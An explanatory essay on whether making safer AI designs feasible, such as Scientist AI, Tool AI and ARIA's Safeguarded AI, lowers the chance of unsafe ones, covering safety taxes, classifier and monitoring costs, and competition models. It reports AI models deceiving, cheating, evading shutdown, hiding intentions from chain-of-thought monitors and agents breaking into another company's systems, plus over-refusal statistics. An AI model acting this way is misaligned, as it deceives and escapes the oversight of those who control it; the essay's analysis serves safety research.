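# Whether making a safe AI design feasible lowers the chance that unsafe designs get built

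## What is being asked, and what would a safer AI design be?

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Much of their work aims to show that developers could use a *safer design*, meaning a way of building very capable systems that makes catastrophe much less likely than the usual way does, while keeping the systems about as useful. An *unsafe design* carries a substantial chance of catastrophe, whether or not its builder believes so. A design is *feasible* once someone has shown that it works well enough for a competent developer to build it. Showing that a safer design is feasible leaves open whether developers who could build it become any less likely to build an unsafe one.

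In 2026, companies usually build AI in two stages. They train a model to imitate a vast amount of human writing, then reward it for results, such as answers that users approve of or code that passes a test. Their products are increasingly *agents*, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions over many steps with little supervision. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, from June 2025, reports that companies like OpenAI and Google want to build virtual employees that can do practically any job. It also reports that critics are worried because models trained this way had misled people, cheated and tried to evade shutdown, though at that time almost always in experiments contrived to provoke such behavior.

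Suppose two developers both know how to build a powerful agent in the usual way, and that the usual way is unsafe. A research group then publishes a safer design. Developer A adopts it. Developer B reads the same paper but carries on as before, perhaps because B's engineers already have working code, because the safer system is somewhat slower or more expensive, or because B thinks the danger is exaggerated. The publication gives B another option but doesn't stop B from building the unsafe design. That design remains *accessible*, meaning that B has the knowledge, money and hardware to build it and no law effectively forbids it.

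Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, leads one of the main efforts to find a safer design. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) relays an interview in which he acknowledged that most leading laboratories still favor autonomous agents, under pressure to profit quickly and cut costs. He also acknowledged that even a safe method could do damage in the wrong hands. The laboratories' current preference is only weak evidence of what they would do with a finished alternative, since nobody can offer them one yet.

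### Three outcomes that could change

"Lowering the danger" can mean several things, and one can easily happen without another. Suppose ten developers are each about to build a very powerful system with an unsafe design. A safer design becomes feasible, and nine switch to it.

- The share of systems that are unsafe falls from ten in ten to one in ten.
- Whether the *first* very powerful system is unsafe depends on who the tenth developer is. If this holdout (a developer who builds the unsafe design although others have chosen the safer one) is a straggler, the first system is safe. If the holdout is the front-runner, maybe because skipping the safer design saved half a year, the first system is unsafe and the nine conversions made no difference to that.
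- Whether anybody *ever* builds an unsafe system has not changed at all. Somebody does.

Which of these matters most depends on how one expects a catastrophe to happen. If harm grows with the number of unsafe systems in use, as road deaths grow with the number of cars with bad brakes, then the share of unsafe systems matters most, and converting nine in ten to a safe design would be a great success. If the first very powerful system gives its owner a lead that nobody can close, or takes that lead for itself because the owner has lost control, then only the front-runner's choice of design matters. Some harms need only one unsafe system. Bengio's example in the TIME article is an AI that delivers a cure for cancer while another version of it goes rogue and produces wave after wave of bioweapons. Reducing the share of unsafe systems helps against that kind of event only to the extent that it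 makes the single bad case less likely or leaves the world better able to withstand it.

Two people can agree on every fact about a safer design and still disagree about whether it helps. One may be thinking of car brakes, where each car that gets better brakes makes accidents less likely, while the other is thinking of a pandemic, where a single outbreak can harm everyone.

### How feasibility could help, and how it could hurt

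Developers might switch to a safer design if one were feasible. Few people want to cause a catastrophe, so a modest amount of caution could be enough to persuade them if the *safety tax* (the performance, time or money that a developer gives up by choosing the safer design) is small. Bengio's plan for his own design follows similar reasoning. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that the first step is to demonstrate the method, starting with open-source models, and the next is to convince donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training it at the scale of the leading systems.

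A safer design could also make rules easier to agree on. A government that forbids unsafe systems when there is no substitute is asking companies and voters to give up the benefits of powerful AI. Once a substitute exists, it is asking them only to change method. This was the founding idea of a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by its director, Nora Ammann, recounts that the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The plan aimed for a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once. Such a rule would apply to developer B even if B did not find the safer product attractive enough to adopt.

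Safe systems could also be used for defence. They could monitor unsafe systems, find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, or speed up safety research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal for Bengio's design, lists among the design's uses helping researchers build still smarter AIs more safely, which it describes as particularly dangerous work to give to agents. Defence is the only route that can work while some developers refuse to adopt the safe design, because it aims to limit the damage unsafe systems do rather than reduce how many exist.

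Making a safe design feasible could also raise the chance that unsafe designs get built. People sometimes take more risk because an activity has become safer, a pattern known as *risk compensation*. A company that would have held back a more capable system out of caution may go ahead once it can cite a safety method, and the method may cover less than the company thought.

Parts of the safer design may also end up inside unsafe ones. An AI that predicts the world accurately without pursuing goals is a very good component for a machine that does pursue them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the abstract of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system.

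ARIA is a milder case. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David "davidad" Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, wrote that the leading AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that his team's open-source verification tools could supply them. He called this a win-win, with some justification. A proof checker is much harder for a model to game than a set of test cases, and better models would make the tools more useful. But the safety programme would also be helping to improve the systems it had meant to offer an alternative to.

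### The yardstick for the three designs

Bengio's Scientist AI, Anthony Aguirre's Tool AI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI are three prominent proposals for a safer design. All three have to compete with agents that already do long stretches of skilled work. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. As of the end of 2026, nobody has shown a system of any of the three designs that matches these agents across the range of their work.

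### Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this design. Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to what they call implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, which they think can arise from standard training in two ways. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Rewarding a model for the effects of its answers can also reinforce answers that steer people. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both.

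The design pairs a world model, which proposes explanations for what has been observed, with a question-answering part, which estimates how probable a statement is. In the 2026 version, an Explainer proposes the explanations and a Predictor assigns the probabilities. When the user asks about a statement *y* in a context *x*, the Predictor returns a number, Q(*y* | *x*). This number aims to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a reasoner with a given starting opinion should assign to *y* after taking account of all the data. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" when its answers are close to the posterior and do not depend on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be badly mistaken if it has poor data or too little computing power.

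LawZero's scheme prepares the training data in a way that is meant to stop the model from imitating what people write. If a website claims that some herb cures malaria, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. In LawZero's scheme, the dataset records that this website *claimed* on this date that the herb cures malaria, which is true whether or not the herb works. The statement "the herb cures malaria" enters as a hidden variable. During training, the Explainer must always include that statement among the possible reasons for the claim, along with others, such as that the website sells the herb, and the Predictor must estimate how likely the statement is to be true. Someone who later asks about the herb in the factual form should then get an estimate of the truth rather than what people tend to write. The dataset records direct measurements, executed computations and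 proven theorems as plain facts, and nearly everything else as somebody's claim.

The scheme guards against steering with a training rule that LawZero calls consequence invariance. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after it issues a prediction may influence the current training run. Engineers may not even choose between two saved versions of the model based on which did better in the world. They can add later events to the dataset for a future run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it is never rewarded for those effects.

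If the larger system has to act, for instance by running a search or using a tool, separate, auditable code carries out the action. Before releasing an answer or taking a step, that code uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

The case for safety then comes down to an inequality:

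probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here a dangerous Predictor is one that would cause the specified harm with more than a tolerated probability even behind the safeguard. To define R, sort all possible Predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any band, counted before training has favoured anything. C is the factor by which training can raise that fraction. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous within any band, and training multiplies this by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

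Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many underestimates of risk that fit together across many separate queries, and very few Predictors would have that pattern by accident. C should stay small because no training signal points towards the pattern.

The inequality follows almost trivially if one accepts the two quantities, so the argument depends on them, and nobody has measured either for a real system. A sceptic might point out that a network has to represent scheming well to predict people who scheme. Experiments seem like the way to find out whether that representation makes the dangerous pattern more common among *accurate* Predictors than among Predictors in general, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

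A related problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a model's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Bengio claims a partial answer in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which is that the system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. The 2026 paper concedes that beliefs no sentence can express might escape its checks, but argues that they would still have to produce the rare, coordinated pattern of errors to do harm.

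A developer who chooses the safer design mainly gives up the agent. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, LawZero says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may hold for a predictor, but it does not settle whether customers would value a predictor with a cautious safeguard as much as a virtual employee, and the paper leaves competitive performance to separate premises. The formal case also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, malicious inputs or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor, although LawZero says that its current research is moving towards agentic extensions.

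The design is far from finished. Everything else in it depends on the step that turns raw text into facts and claims, but the paper lists requirements for that step without giving a completed algorithm. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured no results from a trained Scientist AI. The one experimental study on the page tested whether existing open models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating "core components" at scale, which suggests that work at scale had barely begun.

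*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the team had a staff of roughly 40 and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. That is less ambitious than replacing agents, but Bengio has said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so somebody would have to pay for one at the scale of the leading systems.

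LawZero has since turned to even shorter-term goals, Bengio said in a late 2026 interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He now thought things could go wrong earlier than he had expected before the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. He said LawZero's main goal was to demonstrate a way to train models without teaching them to cheat and hide it, which current training does almost systematically.

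### Tool AI

Bengio proposes a specific system, whereas Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposes a boundary between safer and more dangerous kinds of AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he sorts AI systems by how capable, general and autonomous they are. He places the danger in systems that are high in all three and calls everything else Tool AI. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable but only at Go. Systems that combine two of the properties have more uses and carry more risk, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major effort.

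A developer who wants more than a narrow tool can combine several. In Aguirre's composite systems, AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some components may be black boxes, but none comes near human-level general intelligence by itself. Only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable, and it has to stay under strict control. By control he means that people remain central to important decisions and that there is a guarantee on what the system can do wherever it acts alone. A guarantee, for him, is a numerical probability for some event and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already have to supply such guarantees, and he hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply them for AI.

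He acknowledges that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive, and he calls this a real drawback. But he argues that researchers with good tools will achieve most of the benefits, and that any benefits only a fully autonomous general system could deliver will still be available later, when somebody can build one safely.

This is a strong argument about what humanity should do, but it gives developer B little reason to wait, since waiting may mean that a rival takes the market. Aguirre does not really claim otherwise. His chapter assumes that governments have already closed what he calls the Gates to superhuman general AI (he would use limits on computing power and strict liability, among other means), so Tool AI depends on a common rule from the start. That dependence extends to users, because, as he notes, once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably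 strip out its safeguards.

In one sense Tool AI has existed for years, since AlphaGo and speech recognition clearly qualify. The ambitious version, a composite system that rivals the best agents under guaranteed human control, does not exist. Programmers can currently prove properties such as "a person can switch this off" only for quite short programs. Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that society could "probably" manage Tool AI, but he limited that judgment to systems about as powerful as the best at the time. The agents of late 2026 are much more powerful.

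### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. Its original design accepts that the AI may be untrustworthy and relies on checking its output for safety. To build a controller for an electricity grid, for example, people and AI together write a mathematical model of the grid, including what is uncertain about it. They also write a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with leaving the grid alone. A powerful AI then designs the controller and must also produce a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification within the model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the controller is not used on the grid if the check fails.

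This can work because certificates are often hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity somewhat like energy. If it keeps falling whatever state the system starts from, the system must settle down. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a complicated network, but a machine can search for one, and nobody needs to trust the machine because a wrong answer fails the check.

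The guarantee applies only to the model of the grid. If the model leaves out ice on the power lines, the proof stays valid even when ice causes a blackout. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. A developer who accepts the scheme gives up, at least for now, every use for which nobody can write down a model and a specification, which includes most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. A programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter, but the effort of proving scaled poorly with the size of the system. ARIA hopes that AI will reduce that effort.

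In the terms used above, the programme first aimed to make a rule easier to agree on, but has since turned to defence. In November 2025 it cancelled its machine-learning branch shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said that he would more likely than not have picked no winner, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the needed abilities. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency gives as its reason that progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead work on making society more resilient. The programme now funds eight projects, with £22 million, to find out whether AI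 can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

ARIA did not present governments with a finished demonstration, so the episode does not test whether a working safe design can win people over. It is evidence about timing, because the original plan needed the most dangerous systems to stay out of general reach until the demonstration was ready, and by ARIA's own account they became available sooner.

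## What does a developer give up by choosing the safer design?

Developer B may keep the usual design just to avoid the safety tax, which has several parts. The safer system might be less capable. It might work more slowly, perhaps because it stops to ask a person for approval. The checks around it might need extra *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems). It might take longer to develop, which gives a rival time to reach the market first. Some customers might also want things it can't do at all.

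Researchers often use the term "safety tax" more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data, which means training the finished model a little further on examples of safe behaviour. That loss is easier to measure, but it is only part of what a developer gives up, and a method can bring it close to zero while increasing another loss.

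### The safety-performance frontier

Some AI designs are worse than another available design in both safety and performance, so nobody has a reason to build them. The remaining designs form the Pareto frontier, along which a developer can get more safety only by accepting less performance.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues urge developers to expand this frontier, usually by making a safe design perform better. Suppose an agent that asks for approval before every action takes ten hours to do a job that an unsupervised agent finishes in six. If engineers limit the requests to consequential actions, such as expensive purchases, and the job then takes seven hours, the tax falls from four hours to one with little loss of safety. Sometimes there is no trade-off. For example, models that write out their reasoning before answering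 perform better and are easier to oversee.

Shah and colleagues don't expect developers to be able to adopt every safe design without giving up much. A "quantilizer", for example, picks at random from the best few percent of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one. The theory is that harmful ways of exploiting a badly specified goal take more optimization to find. Shah and colleagues doubt that the added safety will be worth what developers give up, because the method holds back all of the agent's planning. They recommend measuring these trade-offs in conditions as close as possible to real use.

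The performance a developer gives up by choosing the safer design also depends on how well the unsafe design performs. If the safer system improves from 50 completed tasks a day to 70 while the unsafe one improves from 60 to 100, the gap triples from 10 tasks a day to 30.

### When switching pays

Suppose that a developer counts only its own losses. Let *p*ᵤ be the probability of catastrophe that it expects from the unsafe design, and *p*ₛ the probability that it expects from the safer one. *L* is what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe, and *T* is the safety tax in money. The developer switches when

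(*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ) × *L* > *T*

The left side is the private loss that it expects to avoid. The condition for society has the same form, with *H*, the harm to everybody, in place of *L*. (If part of *T* is sales that go to a rival, society doesn't lose that part, so the social case for switching is stronger still.)

In this invented example, the unsafe design has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the safer one has a 0.2% chance. A catastrophe would cost the developer $500 billion and the world as a whole $50 trillion. Switching to the safer design would cost the developer $20 billion. It would reduce the developer's expected loss from a catastrophe by 1.8% of $500 billion, or $9 billion, which is less than half the cost of switching. It would reduce the world's expected loss by $900 billion, or 45 times that cost. The developer therefore keeps the unsafe design. To change that by cutting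 costs alone, a safety researcher would have to get the cost of switching below $9 billion.

This developer would also switch if it gave other people's losses just over 1% of the weight it gives its own. But the probabilities in the condition are the developer's own estimates. A developer who puts the risk of the unsafe design at 0.4% expects switching to save it only $1 billion, and would have to give other people's losses almost a fifth of the weight of its own before a $20 billion tax seemed worth paying. Persuading developers that the danger is real can therefore matter as much as making the safer design cheaper. The condition also leaves out how rivals respond, which can change the result.

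### What safety training does to reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a model also learns to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one version and a long chain of reasoning in the other.

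| Stage of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that it answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short, flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The flat refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but it lost more ability than it had gained from reasoning training. The treatment was crude, taking 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so it is weak evidence of how much ability a careful company would have to give up.

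Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from the wording of the training examples. People or other models had usually written them, so the training also pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. Xie and colleagues had the model rephrase each example in its own words before training. On a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, the original flat refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while the rephrased ones cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original refusals and 96.3% with the rephrased ones. Rephrasing prevented most of the accuracy loss in this case, but with another safety dataset it recovered only 3.4 points.

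Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models for safety and reasoning at the same time. Each training step nudges the model's parameters in some direction. Let *g*ₛ be the direction that would most improve safety and *g*ᵣ the one that would most improve reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, the method replaces *g*ₛ with

*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) × *g*ᵣ

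This subtracts the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. The rest is at right angles to *g*ᵣ, so a small enough step in that direction leaves reasoning almost unchanged.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. One more correct answer on the smallest test raises that average by about 0.7 points, so neither change means much. Safety scores rose from 44% to 93% for the smaller model and from 66% to 94% for the larger one. On a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

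Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and it comes close if we count only test scores. But their 7-billion-parameter model also refused more harmless requests, so a company that sold it would lose some of its uses. On three sets of harmless prompts that overly cautious models tend to refuse, refusals rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, even with extra training to prevent this. Without the extra training, they reached 47.7%.

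All three experiments are about refusing harmful requests. They don't measure whether a model pursues goals of its own, which is the danger Bengio wants Scientist AI to avoid, so a developer could have to give up much more or much less to remove that danger.

### The cost of checking what a model does

Anthropic runs *classifiers* alongside its Claude models. These are separate programs that read conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these increases made the system less practical to deploy.

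The next version judged each answer together with its question. It was more reliable but used about 50% more compute than the first. The Anthropic team then added an initial check that needs almost no extra compute. A simple formula called a linear probe searches Claude's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while generating text, for signs of harmful content. Only the exchanges that the probe flags go on to a classifier that uses more compute. This and other improvements cut the compute required by a factor of 40, to roughly 1% of what it takes to run the model. The system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries and was the most robust that the team had tested.

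Google has made similar savings. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about AI chips, relays that a probe that passed about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The extra cost of a safer design can evidently fall a lot once engineers work on it, even if it looks prohibitive in a first prototype.

A safety classifier can wrongly flag few requests overall but many from a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so better technology should help, but until then most of the burden would fall on professional chemists.

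Biologists face a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which three Claude models had to assess genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, a much better bargain for a laboratory. (The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either.)

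Anthropic's 1% figure covers only conversations about a few kinds of weapon. Monitoring agents for signs that they are acting against their developer's intentions is a bigger job. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now does this whenever outside customers have the model use tools, and that the monitoring takes significant compute. The extra compute needed for safety may be falling for answering questions but rising for running agents.

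### The cost of readable reasoning

Monitors work better when they can read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment on what a developer gives up to keep that possible. The company trained a family of models with up to a 100-fold difference in initial training compute, then compared models of different sizes at the same level of ability in mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its behaviour was easier to monitor.

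*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores monitorability by multiplying two rates: how often a monitor spots a behaviour when it occurs, and how often it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. Random guessing would score 0.25.

A developer that chooses the smaller model accepts slightly lower ability and spends more compute on each answer. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a *monitorability tax*. Its estimate of the tax leaves out the extra time customers may have to wait. OpenAI also trained each model only once and tested the models on tasks similar to those they were trained on, so the size of the tax in ordinary use is uncertain.

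An earlier OpenAI paper from March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, used the same phrase for a different sacrifice. Developers can reward a model for a chain of thought that looks innocent. A little of this training made OpenAI's agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they kept cheating and stopped writing down their intentions. A developer who wants the chain of thought to keep showing a model's intentions may therefore have to give up this training and the improvement it brings.

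Developers could have to give up much more in the future to keep a model's reasoning readable. Shah and colleagues say models might gain a lot from reasoning in a form that people can't read, and that more work is needed to find out how much. Developers can also lose readability without choosing to. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports the company's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, a change OpenAI did not intend.

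### Do tools lose to agents?

The losses measured so far come from making the usual kind of system safer. Aguirre's Tool AI and the basic version of Scientist AI are more drastic, because they do without highly autonomous general agents. Nobody has measured what a developer would lose by giving those up, but people have argued about it for years.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the case against tools in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He first argued that a tool has to wait for a person to act on its recommendations, while an agent acts on its own. A company with an agent therefore beats a company with a tool in a business where seconds matter, or where a job takes thousands of small steps.

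Gwern's second argument is about learning, and it is more troubling for anyone who hopes that a system that only predicts can compete with agents. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think about each problem. Suppose a computer network keeps failing. A tool has to diagnose the fault from whatever records people give it, but an agent can run a test that distinguishes between the two most likely causes. The agent ends up better at diagnosis as well as repair. If he is right, even a developer who wants only good answers has a reason to build an agent.

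Eric Drexler took the opposite view in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task. Shah and colleagues draw on him to argue that work such as finding cures for diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. They accept that having a person issue the commands adds some overhead, but doubt that it sacrifices much of the value. Drexler's approach also offers an answer to the argument about learning, since the work of improving AI can be divided among services. For example, one service could propose experiments, another could run them, and a third could train the next model.

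The products AI companies sell in 2026 fit Gwern's first argument well. The toolkit rewrite that Ammann cites was valuable largely because nobody had to approve each step. Customers who want weeks of engineering work done have a strong reason to prefer a system that can work on its own.

The argument about learning has held up partly. OpenAI describes the reward-based training of reasoning models as effectively a search for the chains of thought that help most in earning the reward. The models learn how to use their own thinking time, much as Gwern expected. Choosing data well also matters. Training never stabilized when Sun and colleagues chose examples at random, but it did when they picked examples of suitable difficulty for each model. They didn't need an agent to choose the data, which is how Drexler would have wanted it done. They used a fixed procedure that scored the examples, discarded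 the easy ones and sampled from the rest.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might manage with read-only internet access and a short list of sites it may change, restrictions that would be unworkable for a human engineer. Such an agent could still work alone for days.

A developer that gives up agents therefore probably loses little if it sells answers, but a lot if it sells finished projects. This works against the safer designs, because leading companies want to build virtual employees. Nobody has yet offered customers a set of bounded services that can do the same work as agents, so the popularity of agents doesn't prove that Drexler was wrong about what such services could do.

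### Why a low tax may not be enough

A developer can also accept or reject a safety measure for reasons that have little to do with how much usefulness it sacrifices. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when that sacrifice is a good guide to the developer's choice. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI could do, often assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Under that assumption, someone who wants more safety can either invent measures that provide more of it for the same sacrifice or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

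In this model, lost usefulness can be measured as lost speed. Redwood gives the example of a safety measure that reduces usefulness as much as slowing all of a developer's work by 20%. A 24-month project would then take 30 months, which would use up a six-month lead over the nearest rival.

The model fits well when a developer takes the danger seriously but has a competitor close behind. It also fits when worried employees can bargain with the company, perhaps by threatening to quit, because they can ask for the measures that reduce the danger most for a given sacrifice by the company. In both cases, a safety measure is more likely to be used if the developer gives up less by using it.

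Lost usefulness is a poor guide to which safety measures a company will accept when the pressure comes from people who see the danger differently, such as regulators, the public or employees who haven't studied the matter. A company that wants to satisfy them will choose whatever does so with the least sacrifice, which may do little for safety. Redwood thinks these cases may well be the more important ones. Lost usefulness still helps predict what a company will accept, but other things may matter more, including how easy the demand is to understand, who likes it and whether an outsider can check compliance.

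Developers give up a lot by choosing Safeguarded AI, but it has the advantage that a regulator could check whether a company had built it by running the certificate checker itself. A regulator would find it much harder to tell whether a company had actually built Scientist AI.

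## Does total risk fall when safety becomes cheaper?

Even if the safety tax falls almost to zero and every developer adopts the safer design, including developer B, total risk could stay the same. The safer design is less dangerous than the usual one *at similar usefulness*, but developers can use it to build more capable systems, until these are as dangerous as the ones they would have built without it.

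In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of AI competition, the safety-performance tradeoff model, around the possibility that total risk might not fall when safety becomes easier to achieve. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, introduces the model with a puzzle in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all of them, with a fairly small loss in performance. (Aligning a system means making it act according to human values.) They tell every relevant company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are just as risky as before.

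Modeling Cooperation, the research group that turned the model into an interactive web app, says risk compensation is part of the explanation. People who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets may take a few more risks, but they usually still end up safer. After a safety breakthrough, AI companies may take on enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit, because each wants to outcompete its rivals and can now pursue a riskier and more capable system.

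### A company with room to grow

An invented example, much simpler than the published model and not taken from it, shows how a safety gain can disappear completely. One company is deciding how capable to make its next system. Let *p* be the system's performance, and suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is *c* × *p*, so that a system twice as capable is twice as dangerous. Safety research makes *c* smaller. The system is worth *p* to the company if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. Its expected value is therefore

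*p* × (1 − *cp*) = *p* − *cp*²

As performance rises, this value changes at the rate 1 − 2*cp*. The company gains from more performance as long as that rate is positive, and stops when it reaches zero, at *p* = 1/(2*c*). The risk at that point is

*c* × 1/(2*c*) = 1/2

The *c* has cancelled out, so changing it doesn't change the risk. If *c* is 0.10, the company builds a system with a performance of 5 and a 50% risk. If researchers then halve *c* to 0.05, it builds one with a performance of 10 and a 50% risk. The expected value of the system doubles from 2.5 to 5, so the company has good reason to adopt the safer method, and its customers get a better product. But the adoption wouldn't show that the world had become safer.

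This changes when the company reaches a *performance ceiling*, the level of capability beyond which further gains are too costly to pursue at a given time. Suppose the ceiling is 10, which the company just reaches when *c* is 0.05. If researchers cut *c* further to 0.02, the company would like a performance of 25 but can't get past 10, so the risk falls to 0.02 × 10, or 20%. Any further cut in *c* lowers the risk proportionally.

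The ceiling rises, though, as chips and training methods improve. If it doubled every year, it would go from 10 to 25 in about sixteen months, and the risk would return to 50% unless safety research had also advanced.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose that two companies, *i* and *j*, compete for a market, and that only the winner's system goes into wide use. Company *i* wins with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ), so the more capable system is more likely to win. Each company maximises

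*p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) × (1 − *cp*ᵢ)

which is the value of the system, times the chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The maximum is easiest to find by taking logarithms and setting the rate of change to zero:

2/*p*ᵢ − 1/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) − *c*/(1 − *cp*ᵢ) = 0

The companies are identical, so both choose the same performance *p*. The first two terms then come to 2/*p* − 1/(2*p*), or 3/(2*p*). Setting this equal to *c*/(1 − *cp*) and multiplying out gives 3(1 − *cp*) = 2*cp*, so *cp* = 3/5. The risk is 60%, and again it doesn't depend on *c*. With three such companies it would be 62.5%, and it would approach two-thirds as the number of companies grew.

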